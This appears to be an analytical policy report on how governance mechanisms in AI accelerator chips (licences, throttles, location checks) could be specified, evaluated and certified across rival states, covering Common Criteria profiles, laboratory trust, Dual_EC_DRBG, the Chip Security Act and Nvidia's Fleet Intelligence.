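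With 30-day licences and weekly renewals, honest owners could withstand a 23-day outage of the licensing system, while a defiant owner would have up to 30 days of unrestricted use. Ten-day licences would cut that use to 10 days, but an outage of more than three days could start slowing down honest owners' chips. A regulator that wanted short licences would need a very reliable system for issuing them.

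### Who may change the rules

One update method in NIAP's profile requires proof that someone is physically present at the machine. This protects a server from remote hackers, but it would not protect an AI chip from its owner, who can always be present. Eurosmart offers two optional packages for loading software. One allows loading only in a secure environment before the customer receives the chip, and the other allows authorised users to load software afterwards. A governance component needs the second package because its rules and firmware will change during its working life, but the authorised user must not be the chip's owner.

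The illustrative profile requires both the chipmaker and the regulator to sign ordinary firmware updates. The firmware interprets the rules that the regulator signs, so a chipmaker that could update firmware alone could change the rules' effect without editing them. Requiring both signatures lets either party block an urgent repair. To limit that risk, the chipmaker alone may sign a temporary repair, which expires after a fixed period unless the regulator signs it too.

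The owner cannot veto updates but can see each one and the regulator's explanation of it. An owner who refuses an update keeps the existing firmware until the licence expires.

### Keeping the owner's data private

The narrow boundary also helps protect the owner's privacy. A component can count clock cycles and control a throttle without any connection to the memory that holds the owner's data. If the chip has no such connection, evaluators can confirm this from the circuit design and don't need to show that complex software will never misuse a connection.

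The component's messages could still reveal information, so the illustration limits them to the chip's identity, its firmware version, the challenge and its answer, the licence number and whether the throttle is active. The count of clock cycles stays on the chip because sending it would show how heavily the owner was using the chip. Owners can copy every outgoing message and compare it with the published format.

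That comparison misses one way of leaking information. Many signature methods use a fresh random number for each signature, and a malicious component could choose that number to send out a few bits at a time. The illustration therefore requires a method that allows only one valid signature for each message.

### Assurance requirements

The illustration uses the same assurance package as Eurosmart's profile, which is EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5, stronger security at development sites and a procedure for handling reported flaws. An owner who discovers a flaw may prefer to keep it secret, so the illustration changes the procedure to require the chipmaker to pass every report it receives to the regulator, whoever sent it. The illustration also uses the payment-card industry's minimum score for exploitation.

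The tests for key generation can follow NIAP's profile, with one exception. Under that profile, for most methods, evaluators have the product generate 25 RSA key pairs for each supported combination of settings and compare them with the output of a known correct implementation. For one method, if the comparison is impossible, they may check that the keys satisfy a list of mathematical conditions. Keys with Infineon's ROCA flaw would probably have satisfied those conditions, so the illustration allows only the comparison.

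The drafter must also choose how much freedom to give vendors who claim to follow the profile. Eurosmart requires "strict" conformance, under which vendors must meet every requirement but may add functions, which can bring added assumptions. NIAP requires "exact" conformance, which does not allow such additions. The illustration follows NIAP so that a vendor cannot reintroduce the assumption of a trusted administrator along with a new feature.

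If the profile required AVA_VAN.5, fewer governments would automatically accept the certificate. BSI (2026) explains that the worldwide recognition agreement covers ordinary certificates only up to EAL2, plus certificates for products that exactly follow a "collaborative" profile such as DSC-iTC's. The European agreement stops at EAL4 except in fields such as smart cards. If AI chips did not qualify for that exception, the countries involved would need a separate agreement to recognise the full evaluation.

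### Who writes profiles, and how long it takes

Four companies that make secure chips or cards, Infineon, NXP, STMicroelectronics and Thales, developed the security chip profile through Eurosmart. A commercial laboratory evaluated the profile and BSI certified it. These companies know a great deal about attacks on their products, but they also helped write the rules that laboratories apply to those products. Nvidia and its competitors would have to contribute to a profile for AI chips because they know the designs best. The regulator should keep control of the list of attackers and the assumptions, since a small change to either could mean that the chip's owner no longer counts as an attacker.

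An international technical community usually starts with a short statement of what governments and industry want. For dedicated security components, a working group of the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB) wrote that statement, *Dedicated Security Components (DSC) Essential Security Requirements* (2016). The group considered the existing security chip profile but found that it focused on makers of separate chips instead of device makers and lacked the status needed for worldwide recognition. Vendors, laboratories and certification schemes then drafted the full profile together. DSC-iTC's 2020 version credits Apple and Samsung as the industry contributors.

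That process was slow. The statement of requirements is from May 2016, DSC-iTC's draft is from 2019, and the first version appeared in September 2020. The first revision took another four years. NIAP developed its platform profile much faster, starting in November 2020 and publishing it in February 2022.

Updating a profile can be quicker still. Eurosmart's *Public Consultation on Draft PP-0084* (2025) gave the public 12 days in September to comment on the revised security chip profile, and BSI issued the certificate in February 2026. But that revision was mainly meant to bring the 2014 text into line with the 2022 edition of Common Criteria. The drafters of a profile for AI chips would have to agree on new requirements and on a less familiar attacker.

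If a new profile took as long as the dedicated component profile, AI chipmakers could release four generations of chips before the first version was ready. The quickest route might be to add an optional package to Eurosmart's profile, which already has five. The package would need to cover only location, licences and the throttle, because it could rely on the profile's existing requirements for physical protection and random numbers. NIAP's platform profile does not currently allow add-on modules, so NIAP would have to revise it first. Eurosmart is already preparing another version of its profile to reflect the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, and AI chipmakers and regulators could use that revision to propose a package.

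## Who could evaluate chips for rival companies and states

Someone has to carry out the test that a protection profile sets for an AI chip. The chipmaker would prefer a lenient laboratory, its competitors would like to see what the laboratory sees, and a rival government may suspect that the laboratory works for the other side. Existing schemes have long experience with vendors' influence and trade secrets, but very little with evaluating one product for two hostile states.

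### When the vendor pays

A laboratory that depends on vendors for its income has a reason to be lenient, but it is hard to measure how much this affects security evaluations. The evaluators who passed the two faulty payment terminals may have been lenient or may not have known about the attack, and outsiders cannot tell which because the reports are confidential.

Pollution audits provide clearer evidence. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned a random auditor paid from a common fund, and a second team repeated some of the measurements. These auditors reported more honestly, and their factories cut pollution. Because the experiment introduced these changes together, it cannot show which one mattered most.

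A regulator could try the same approach with AI chips by collecting fees from chipmakers and assigning the laboratories itself. Chipmakers would then be less likely to get a laboratory that already knows their product, and the regulator would have few to choose from, since few laboratories can test at AVA_VAN.5. Repeating an attack on a chip also takes longer than repeating a pollution reading.

Accreditation is a weaker safeguard, since it mainly checks competence and procedures. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which approves phones, routers and other radio equipment, requires accreditors to reassess its laboratories at least every two years. Its certification bodies must also retest a sample of the product types they have approved. In *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), the FCC ordered changes to this retesting, promised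 stronger enforcement against fraudulent test reports and set up a confidential channel for reporting violations. Retesting would suit AI chips too, especially if a different laboratory tested chips taken from ordinary stock, which the vendor could not have prepared for the test.

### Designs that competitors want to see

A laboratory that evaluated chips for Nvidia, AMD and Google would see parts of all three companies' designs before the products went on sale. The FCC worries about the same early access at laboratories that test radio equipment, and the Justice Department warned the FCC that foreign adversaries could use the approval system to take American companies' intellectual property.

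The FCC's example of fast copying is weak evidence that laboratories leak. The FCC cites a book's account of how Huawei, Oppo and Vivo released phones resembling Apple's iPhone X within months. The account does not connect the copying to a laboratory, and anyone who bought an iPhone X could see several of the features that an Apple employee listed as similar, such as the wallpaper.

Laboratories normally sign confidentiality agreements and limit each project to named staff. A vendor can also have evaluators read its most sensitive files on its own premises. Composite evaluation also limits disclosure, because the second laboratory does not need the component's full design. An AI chipmaker could reveal even less by keeping the certified part of the chip small, although evaluators would still need to see how the calculating circuits depend on the throttle.

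Using a separate laboratory for each chipmaker would protect secrets better, but each laboratory would learn from fewer products. The smart-card industry's attack group addresses this problem by discussing fictional designs, and AI chipmakers could do the same.

All of this depends on contracts that a court can enforce. A chipmaker can sue a laboratory that sells its design to a competitor, but it has little recourse if a foreign intelligence service orders the laboratory to hand the design over.

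### Which governments accept one another's certificates

Governments that use Common Criteria have a system for trusting foreign laboratories, the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). Each member accepts certain certificates from the others, so a vendor does not have to repeat the evaluation in every country. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* lists 31 countries. Eighteen are "authorizing" members, which issue certificates that the rest accept:

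- the United States and Canada
- France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Spain and Sweden
- Australia, India, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and South Korea
- Qatar and Turkey

The other 13, including the United Kingdom and Israel, are "consuming" members, which accept certificates but do not issue them under the arrangement. Cyprus also joined as a consuming member in July 2025, according to its Digital Security Authority, bringing total membership to 32.

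China and Russia are not members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), and neither is Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. China could evaluate AI chips itself, since it has its own evaluation system and has already developed a national alternative to the Trusted Platform Module, but CCRA members would not have to accept the results.

Even members normally recognize each other's certificates only up to EAL2, whose attack test is three grades below the AVA_VAN.5 that a governance mechanism would probably need. If the Netherlands certified an AI chip at AVA_VAN.5, Japan would only be obliged to accept the part of the work that EAL2 covers. Friendly governments are cautious because the result of an attack test depends heavily on the evaluators' skill, which is hard to judge from abroad.

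The arrangement also requires governments to carry out or supervise the certification. Sweden's FMV explains that the EU's new scheme hands this work to private bodies, and that the CCRA has created a procedure for them to keep using its mark. The handover was still incomplete in April 2026, when France's cybersecurity agency was still issuing certificates.

An ally may find government supervision reassuring, but a rival probably would not. Spain's certification body belongs to the national intelligence service, and Canada's belongs to the agency that intercepts foreign communications. The US National Security Agency (NSA) runs the American scheme. All three schemes have good reasons to employ people who understand attacks, but the agencies that run them also break into foreign systems.

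### The US rule against Chinese-controlled laboratories

Distrust between the United States and China now extends to much simpler tests. Laboratories recognised by the FCC measure things such as radio interference and users' exposure to radiation, but do not try to break into the device. According to the FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2025), laboratories in China tested about 75% of the devices the agency certified.

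In May 2025 the FCC decided to stop recognising any laboratory that a "prohibited entity" owns, controls or directs. The term covers governments that the US Commerce Department calls foreign adversaries, as well as companies on several trade and military blacklists. A stake of 10% counts as ownership, and laboratories must report every stake of 5% or more. The same rule applies to the bodies that issue certificates and to those that accredit laboratories.

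The FCC first moved against seven laboratories that the Chinese government owned or controlled. By the end of April 2026, it had stopped recognising 23, including joint ventures between the Chinese inspection group CCIC and two Western testing companies, UL and TÜV Rheinland. A joint venture was therefore not acceptable to the FCC just because it had a respected Western partner such as TÜV Rheinland, which also issued the certificate for Rambus's encryption cores.

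The rule depends on who controls a laboratory, so the FCC does not have to show that the laboratory falsified a result. This makes the rule easier to enforce, but a laboratory cannot avoid it by doing good work. China could apply the same test to any American laboratory. If both countries used it for AI chips, each would reject the other's laboratories, and laboratories in allied countries might not satisfy both sides either.

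Excluding laboratories also reduces testing capacity. In 2024, laboratories in the United States and in countries with mutual recognition agreements tested only about 16% of the devices that the FCC approved. The FCC acknowledges that excluding laboratories reduced the supply of testing. It now offers faster reviews of some new technologies to companies that use laboratories in the United States or partner countries. A regulator of AI chips would start with far fewer suitable laboratories than the FCC.

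### Dual_EC_DRBG: suspicion of the standard itself

An honest laboratory offers no protection if the standard it tests against contains a backdoor. In 2006, NIST, which some proposals would put in charge of evaluating AI chips, published Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the NSA had helped develop. The method used two fixed points on a curve, $P$ and $Q$, and the standard did not adequately explain where they came from.

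In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out the danger. If whoever chose the points knew a number $d$ such that

$$P = dQ,$$

that person could predict the generator's future output after seeing a small amount of it. Nobody else could feasibly calculate $d$ from the two points. The researchers did not claim that anyone had kept such a number, and the standard stayed in force.

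In 2013, newspapers reported on leaked documents suggesting that the NSA had deliberately weakened encryption standards. NIST then advised against using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG and removed it from its recommendations the following year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the NSA's role as speculation, but a rival state could refuse a new American standard without proof.

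Conformance testing could not have caught this weakness, because a product that carried out the method perfectly would still pass. Someone else can also take over a backdoor. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper discovered unauthorised code in its firewalls, and researchers found that someone had replaced Juniper's value of $Q$ with another. Whoever made the change could have used the generator's weakness to read customers' encrypted traffic.

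A protection profile should explain each of its fixed values and design choices. Cryptographers often derive constants from a public source, such as the digits of $\pi$, to show that they did not choose them for a hidden purpose. Aarne and Petrie point out that subtle weaknesses may be even harder to find in physical defences, where the science is less mature.

### China's questions about the H20

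On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with US export limits. The summons came about two weeks after the US government let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts who had supposedly said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It also mentioned US lawmakers' calls for tracking features and asked for supporting documents, according to TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025).

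None of this showed that the H20 had a backdoor. The lawmakers wanted to require features in exported chips, which suggests they did not think existing chips had them. CNAS had written in 2024 that chips on sale contained many of the features a governance mechanism would need, but those features do not by themselves amount to a working remote switch.

In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denies that its chips give anyone remote access or control, and it argues against adding such controls. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia accepts optional software that customers control, and it names "independent validation" as part of good security.

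Independent validation would have been useful, but the two governments had not agreed to accept any evaluator's findings. A laboratory would also have struggled to prove the denial. It could examine one version of the H20 and find no remote shutdown function, but it could not rule out one hidden somewhere in such a large processor. Nvidia also signs the chip's firmware, so a later update might add a function the laboratory never saw. A convincing evaluation would therefore have to cover who can approve updates.

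TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes Nvidia's later location software as optional and installed by the customer, which fits the company's distinction between software and hardware controls. That distinction became less clear when Nvidia required some foreign cloud companies to use its monitoring service.

A summons is not usually a penalty under Chinese law, as Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) explains. By late 2026 Nvidia was selling only small numbers of the newer H200 to China, and Beijing had been slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). Security fears may be one reason, but China also wants its companies to buy domestic chips.

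### An evaluator who keeps a flaw

Any evaluator skilled enough to certify a governance mechanism could also find a way around it. If the evaluator works for a state, reporting any flaw it finds means the state gives up a chance to exploit that flaw.

Governments keep some security flaws secret so they can use them. The NSA used a weakness in Microsoft Windows for years before its attack tool leaked, and in 2017 criminals used the tool to spread the WannaCry ransomware. Nothing suggests that the NSA found the weakness through a Common Criteria evaluation. The US government has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep secret. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report flaws to a government ministry within two days, which could give the state early knowledge of them.

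Suppose a state finds a flaw in a chip that both it and its rival use. If it keeps quiet, it gains $b$ from secretly breaking an agreement. With probability $q$ the rival has found the same flaw and is using it too, which costs the first state $\ell$. If reporting the flaw removes both possibilities, silence pays when

$$b > q\ell.$$

If a state values its own cheating as much as it fears its rival's, so that $b = \ell$, it does better by staying silent whenever $q$ is below 1. It has reason to disclose only if it fears its rival's cheating more than it values its own. That may be true of states that sincerely want an agreement, but other states need watching more.

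### Parallel evaluation

Each side could evaluate the same chip in its own laboratory and trust only its own result. Neither would have to accept the other's staff or methods, but the chipmaker would have to show its design to both. An American chipmaker might need an export licence to do that.

A second laboratory helps if both are honest. If each independently has a 70% chance of finding a particular flaw, the chance that at least one reports it is $1 - 0.3^2$, or 91%. If each reports only half of what it finds, that chance drops to $1 - 0.65^2$, or about 58%, which is worse than the 70% for one honest laboratory. Both figures would probably be lower in practice, because laboratories that rely on the same published attacks tend to miss the same flaws, as EUCLEAK showed.

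Undisclosed flaws are a serious problem for parallel evaluation, in which each side's own laboratory tests the chip. A side whose laboratory broke the chip could still refuse it, but might prefer to approve it and keep the attack secret.

### Joint laboratories and joint designs

In a joint laboratory, evaluators from both sides would work in the same room, perhaps in a third country. If they worked in mixed pairs and recorded every test in a shared log, a successful attack would be hard to hide. But an evaluator could still notice a weakness while reading the design, say nothing, and describe it to their government later.

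Aarne and Petrie would start cooperation earlier, at the design stage. They expect an international body would first adopt a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing products. They doubt commercial designs would be good enough for long, because chipmakers hurry to release products, plan for weaker attackers and tie security features closely to their own proprietary systems.

For the permanent standard, states could design some parts together and require a reason for every choice. A designer who wanted to plant a backdoor would have to justify it to suspicious colleagues. Aarne and Petrie think the tamper-proof enclosure is the part most likely to need a new joint design, because mathematical proofs are less useful there than in software. However, the designers would learn the enclosure's weak points better than anyone else, and each side could take that knowledge home.

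### Open designs

Petrie and colleagues want the whole guarantee system to be open source. Aarne and Petrie cite three projects that could supply parts or serve as models: the open roots of trust Caliptra and OpenTitan, and seL4, an operating system kernel with mathematical proofs that its code meets its specification.

Publishing the design would partly address the risk that a state finds a flaw and keeps it secret. Intelligence agencies could study the design for as long as they liked, but so could university researchers and competing companies, who often want to publish what they find, so a state could not count on a flaw staying secret. Still, the timing flaw in the TPM's public reference code went unreported for years, so publication does not guarantee that anyone will examine the part of the design that contains a flaw.

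Aarne and Petrie suggest giving security researchers randomly selected devices to attack and offering bounties for weaknesses in the design and the production process. They also suggest paying intelligence agencies to try to compromise production. A bounty could easily persuade a graduate student to report a flaw, but it is less likely to persuade a state that could use the flaw to unlock thousands of chips.

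### A component from each side

Aarne and Petrie also suggest that each bloc supply its own security processor. Both processors would follow the same specification, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. One bloc's enclosure could sit inside the other's to protect the circuit that compares the outputs. Countries outside the two blocs could trust the device as long as they did not expect the blocs to collude. Duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from, say, 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

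This arrangement does the most to change the incentive to keep flaws secret. A state can probably defeat the processor it built, so the restraint on it comes from its rival's processor. Each side therefore has a strong reason to find and repair flaws in its own processor, because it restrains the rival. The rival can still look for flaws in that processor and keep them secret, as any other attacker can.

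In a variant, each bloc would build the enclosures for the other's chips and would want them to be as strong as possible. The same approach would be dangerous for the processor that checks licences, because its maker could plant a flaw and use it to shut down the other side's chips. China accused Nvidia of doing something similar with the H20.

### Random selection and destructive inspection

Even if a design is sound, the factory may not have followed it. Aarne and Petrie propose that overseers send finished security processors to randomly chosen test sites, and then examine about one finished device in 1,000 much more thoroughly. Inspectors would check how the device behaves, attack it to see whether it disables itself, and take detailed images of its circuits to compare with the approved design. Customers would also receive randomly mixed devices, so a factory could not direct a tampered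 batch to one buyer.

If inspectors sample 1,000 chips from a million, the chance of selecting at least one altered chip is about 63% if the factory has altered 1,000 and 95% if it has altered 3,000, but less than 10% if it has altered 100. Sampling, like inspections of data centres, is therefore weak against a cheat who needs only a few chips. If inspectors have to destroy whole accelerators priced at $30,000 each, the sample would also cost $30 million.

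An inspector who finds a backdoor added by a rival's factory has good reason to announce it, because it is evidence of cheating. But if the inspector finds an accidental weakness, their government might prefer to keep it secret and exploit it. Sending samples from every batch to both sides and to independent researchers would make a flaw harder to keep secret, although all of them would need expensive imaging equipment.

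### Equipment that a host and an inspector both trust

Nuclear inspectors have worked on a smaller version of this problem. To confirm that a container holds a warhead, an inspector may want to measure its radiation, but the full measurement would reveal secrets about the weapon. Researchers have developed information barriers, which take the measurement inside a closed box and show only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The inspector needs to know that the light is accurate, and the host needs to know that the box reveals nothing else.

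Britain and Norway began developing a device for warhead inspections together in 2007 and kept it simple enough for both sides to check. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University later built one around a type of processor from the 1970s. The processor has few enough circuits to inspect, and nobody making chips at that time could have planned to sabotage a future warhead inspection.

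The two sides can also use random selection. Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical devices, one of which it has altered. If the inspector picks one to use and five others to take apart, the altered device has a 10% chance of being used and a 50% chance of being taken apart. The inspector takes home only devices that have never been near a warhead, so they cannot carry any secrets. Inspectors of AI chips could likewise choose their samples before the owner loaded any data or models.

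Either side could still find a weakness in the shared design and keep it secret. A hidden weakness does less damage in arms-control equipment because the equipment is simple, runs briefly while both sides watch, and can stay under both sides' seals between inspections. An AI chip is far more complicated and runs for years in its owner's building. The practice would therefore transfer more easily to the power sensors and traffic recorders that inspectors might bring into a data centre than to the chips themselves.

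## Proposals to give the task to NIST or allied agencies

Most American proposals deal with one government making rules for chips that its own companies design and sell abroad. This case is easier because it leaves out the problem of trust between rival states, but someone still has to write the requirements, test the chips by attacking them and decide which ones pass.

### Standards, testing and certification

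In a January 2024 report, the think tank CNAS recommended that NIST lead a group of government agencies working on governance mechanisms, and that the United States agree on standards with its allies. CNAS also recommended a red-teaming programme, in which specialists try to defeat the mechanisms. In December 2024, it called for security standards for AI hardware.

Certification is a separate task from writing standards and red-teaming. A standard specifies what chipmakers should build, and a red team looks for ways to break it. If the team reports that it needed four weeks to bypass a throttle, a certification body has to decide whether four weeks is enough and reject products that fall short. Chipmakers would probably push back hardest at this step, because a rejection could lose them sales.

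Later proposals differ in the same ways. The audits that O'Gara and colleagues suggested in 2025 come closest to certification, because an auditor would check each mechanism against a written standard. The $30 million in IFP's proposal would pay for a prototype, which would at least give a laboratory a mechanism to attack. Aarne and Petrie want an international body to begin with a standard based on existing products. The Chip Security Act, which is the closest to becoming law, would require a mechanism on exported chips before any of these standards exists.

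### What NIST has and what it lacks

NIST already does much of the work that supports security evaluations. It sets encryption standards, runs a validation programme, and accredits the commercial laboratories that test products for that programme and for the American Common Criteria scheme. It also publishes guidance on protecting the firmware that starts a computer. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests AI models, so NIST has some experience of running technical evaluations itself, although testing a chip by attacking it takes different skills and equipment.

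NIST is not a regulator, however, so Nvidia could sell the H100 without a certificate. The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls and has the power to stop an export. Both agencies are part of the Commerce Department, so the Secretary of Commerce could ask NIST to write the requirements and the Bureau to enforce them. But the department also promotes American exports, and a Secretary who wanted to help Nvidia's sales would have authority over the people judging its chips.

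Staffing could also be a problem, given the queue for FIPS 140-3 validation. The lack of attack experience is probably more serious, because FIPS 140-3 relies on conformance testing and the American Common Criteria scheme usually requires only AVA_VAN.1. The laboratories that test at AVA_VAN.5 gained much of their experience in Europe, where the smart-card industry pays for such testing. NIST could accept those laboratories' work or spend years paying American ones to develop the same skills.

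### Other agencies that could do it

Five other agencies have relevant experience:

| Agency | Relevant experience | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| US National Security Agency (NSA) | Runs the American Common Criteria scheme and employs people who attack foreign systems | Other countries have good reason to distrust it |
| Germany's BSI | Has certified secure chips, tachograph requirements and Eurosmart's profile | Certified most of the chips affected by EUCLEAK |
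| France's ANSSI | Has certified the TPM profile, and supervises laboratories that test secure chips | Has no authority over American exports |
| UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Is part of GCHQ, which once oversaw Common Criteria certification in Britain | The UK no longer issues these certificates |
| EU's ENISA | Publishes the scoring rules for attacks on smart cards | Prepares certification schemes but does not issue certificates |

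The NSA probably knows the most about how a state could attack a chip, so it would be well suited to running a red team for a domestic regulator. But it would be a poor choice to sign certificates that foreigners must rely on, especially after the suspected NSA backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. The NCSC has the same problem because it is part of GCHQ, an intelligence agency.

BSI and ANSSI are easier for outsiders to accept because they defend systems and leave spying to other agencies. They have also spent decades supervising the kind of evaluation a governance mechanism needs. BSI's record with Infineon is a reason for caution, but any agency that had certified so many chips would probably have missed a flaw.

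An arrangement that combines several organizations might work for American export rules, though China would still have no reason to accept the results. NIST would write the requirements with help from BSI or ANSSI, experienced commercial laboratories would test the chips by attacking them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would block exports of chips that failed.

### How far the Chip Security Act has got

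Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The Senate then added it to its version of the annual defence bill, along with two other measures on chips for China. In November the Trump administration was discussing the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

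On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three measures in the final package. He was the last lawmaker who had to approve them, according to Eastland, who covered the negotiations for Bloomberg. Her sources said the bills had changed very little. As of 4 December negotiators had not released the final wording and neither chamber had voted on it, although Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

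The details below come from *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version that Bill Huizenga, the bill's Republican sponsor, offered for the House defence bill in June. Some may differ in the final law.

### Three ways to comply

The June text requires a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. Despite the name, the mechanism does not have to be on the chip. The Secretary of Commerce can accept any of these methods, or another that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip:

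| Method | Who vouches for the chip | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site | The auditor | Chips that leave between visits, or convincing substitutes |
| Periodic declarations that all chips are accounted for | An American-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body that the Secretary considers reliable | A false or careless declaration |
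| Timed replies to a landmark server | The chip's key and the landmark's operator | A copied key, or altered software |

The "attestations" in Huizenga's text are statements by a company, not signed reports from a device. They suit a firm such as Microsoft that runs its own data centres abroad. The firm must show that it keeps secure control of the chips, including during repairs and disposal. A laboratory could not certify such a promise as it would a chip, but an auditor could check the firm's records.

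Audits are known to be vulnerable to fake hardware. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an editorial supporting the bill, describes a criminal case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and moved labels between machines. An inspector who compared labels with a list might have found nothing missing. Audits would be much stronger if inspectors also made each chip sign a challenge with its private key, because a dummy would not have the real chip's key.

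*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger with no legal background, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. The criticism is fair, since tachograph inspectors learned that evidence can disappear overnight. The Secretary could require random or short-notice audits in the regulations without changing the law.

The text does not apply the requirements to chips inside the United States, so a smuggler could buy untracked chips there and ship them abroad illegally. It also excludes products that are not designed or marketed for data centres, so it might not cover the consumer graphics cards that assembly lines were reportedly rebuilding for AI in 2023.

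### No certifier, and a late look at tampering

The June text gives no role to NIST or any other certification body. The Secretary decides which mechanisms are good enough, after consulting other departments, chipmakers, security experts and research centres. The Secretary could give NIST or a commercial laboratory part of the job but is not required to, and so could accept a mechanism that no independent specialist had tried to defeat.

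The deadlines make an early evaluation unlikely. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026 with the June deadlines intact, the latest dates would be:

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days after enactment | July 2027 |
| Draft regulations | 270 days after enactment | September 2027 |
| Mechanisms required on exported chips | One year after enactment | December 2027 |
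| First assessment of improvements and resistance to tampering | Two years after enactment | December 2028 |
| Any improvements from that assessment required | Two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The first requirement can use only techniques feasible on the day the bill becomes law, which rules out waiting for a new protection profile. Exporters would rely on the mechanisms for up to a year before the first tampering assessment was due. Chips exported in December 2027 would be reaching the end of their three-year working life when the improved mechanisms became compulsory.

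The later stage leaves enough time for certification if someone starts early. A profile that took 15 months, as NIAP's platform profile did, could be ready in spring 2028. One that took about 52 months, as the dedicated component profile did, would be ready in spring 2031, after the last date in the table.

Successive drafts have also become looser. Rehman notes that the May 2025 version allowed 180 days for the first requirement and obliged the Secretary to adopt suitable improvements, whereas the March 2026 version allows a year and makes the improvements optional. Under the March version, the final rule had to require reports to the Bureau when a mechanism fails or someone tampers with it. Under the June text, the rule "may include" such a requirement. This is a significant loss for a governance mechanism, because a regulator can't tell which mechanisms work if it never hears about failures.

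The most useful provision for certification, in the second stage, requires the Secretary to examine how easily someone could tamper with or disable each method and to estimate what it would cost to do so "at-scale". Smart-card scores leave out this cost. The Secretary must repeat the assessment every year for three more years, so the estimates could also show whether attacks were getting cheaper.

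Officials could produce an estimate by asking chipmakers and reading published papers, but they would learn far more by paying a laboratory to defeat the security of some chips, as CNAS's red-teaming programme would.

### What the bill leaves out on purpose

Location checks would have to work on existing hardware, at least at first. The June text does not direct the Secretary to require a location mechanism that needs physical changes to a chip. This makes the rule quicker and cheaper to introduce, but the mechanism gets only the physical protection the chip already has.

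The bill also does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch or geofencing that disables a chip outside an approved area. The same is probably true of renewable licensing. If a chip turned up in the wrong country, the government would know where it was but could not turn it off. FDD Action's *Support H.R. 3447, the Chip Security Act, and Other Measures* (2026) presents the bill as a way to "detect and prevent" smuggling. "Detect" is the more accurate word, although smugglers may be more cautious if they expect to be detected.

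Two other provisions could strengthen the system. One lets the Secretary keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which location checks and random inspections need. Rehman argues that the record should be compulsory, partly because it could later help verify a treaty. The other requires the Secretary to recommend whether countries should get easier access to chips that carry approved mechanisms. Easier access could give honest buyers a reason to want a working mechanism, much as access to foreign roads gave countries a reason to adopt the tachograph.

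The Secretary can also waive the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too heavily, conflict with national security and leave the government unable to deal with foreign rivals' chips in other ways. Congress must receive 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### Fleet Intelligence

Many companies may comply by using Nvidia's own monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. When the tool was still optional, Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it was unlikely to do much against smuggling. Nvidia later required cloud firms in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted official partner status and better access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

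Nvidia's November 2026 rule for foreign AI cloud firms applies whether or not they want partner status. These firms will use a tool to show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. According to TechRadar, Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to customers who break it.

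Neither CBS News nor TechRadar mentions an independent evaluation of the tool. Nvidia has made the agent that runs on customers' servers open source, so researchers can read its code. This helps customers who worry about spying, since the agent only reads data and cannot disable a chip. It helps regulators less, because they need to know whether an owner with full control of the server could replace the agent or feed it false readings.

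The H100's FIPS 140-3 certificate does not close this gap, because, as TecnoAndroid reports, the tool's cryptographic check does not work on Hopper chips.

A laboratory could test the tool without first examining a whole accelerator. The evaluators would get administrator access to some servers and try to make chips in one country appear to be in another, or to make one chip respond as if it were two. They could report the time, equipment and number of chips that each successful attempt needed. The Commerce Department could require such a test before accepting the tool's results in an audit.

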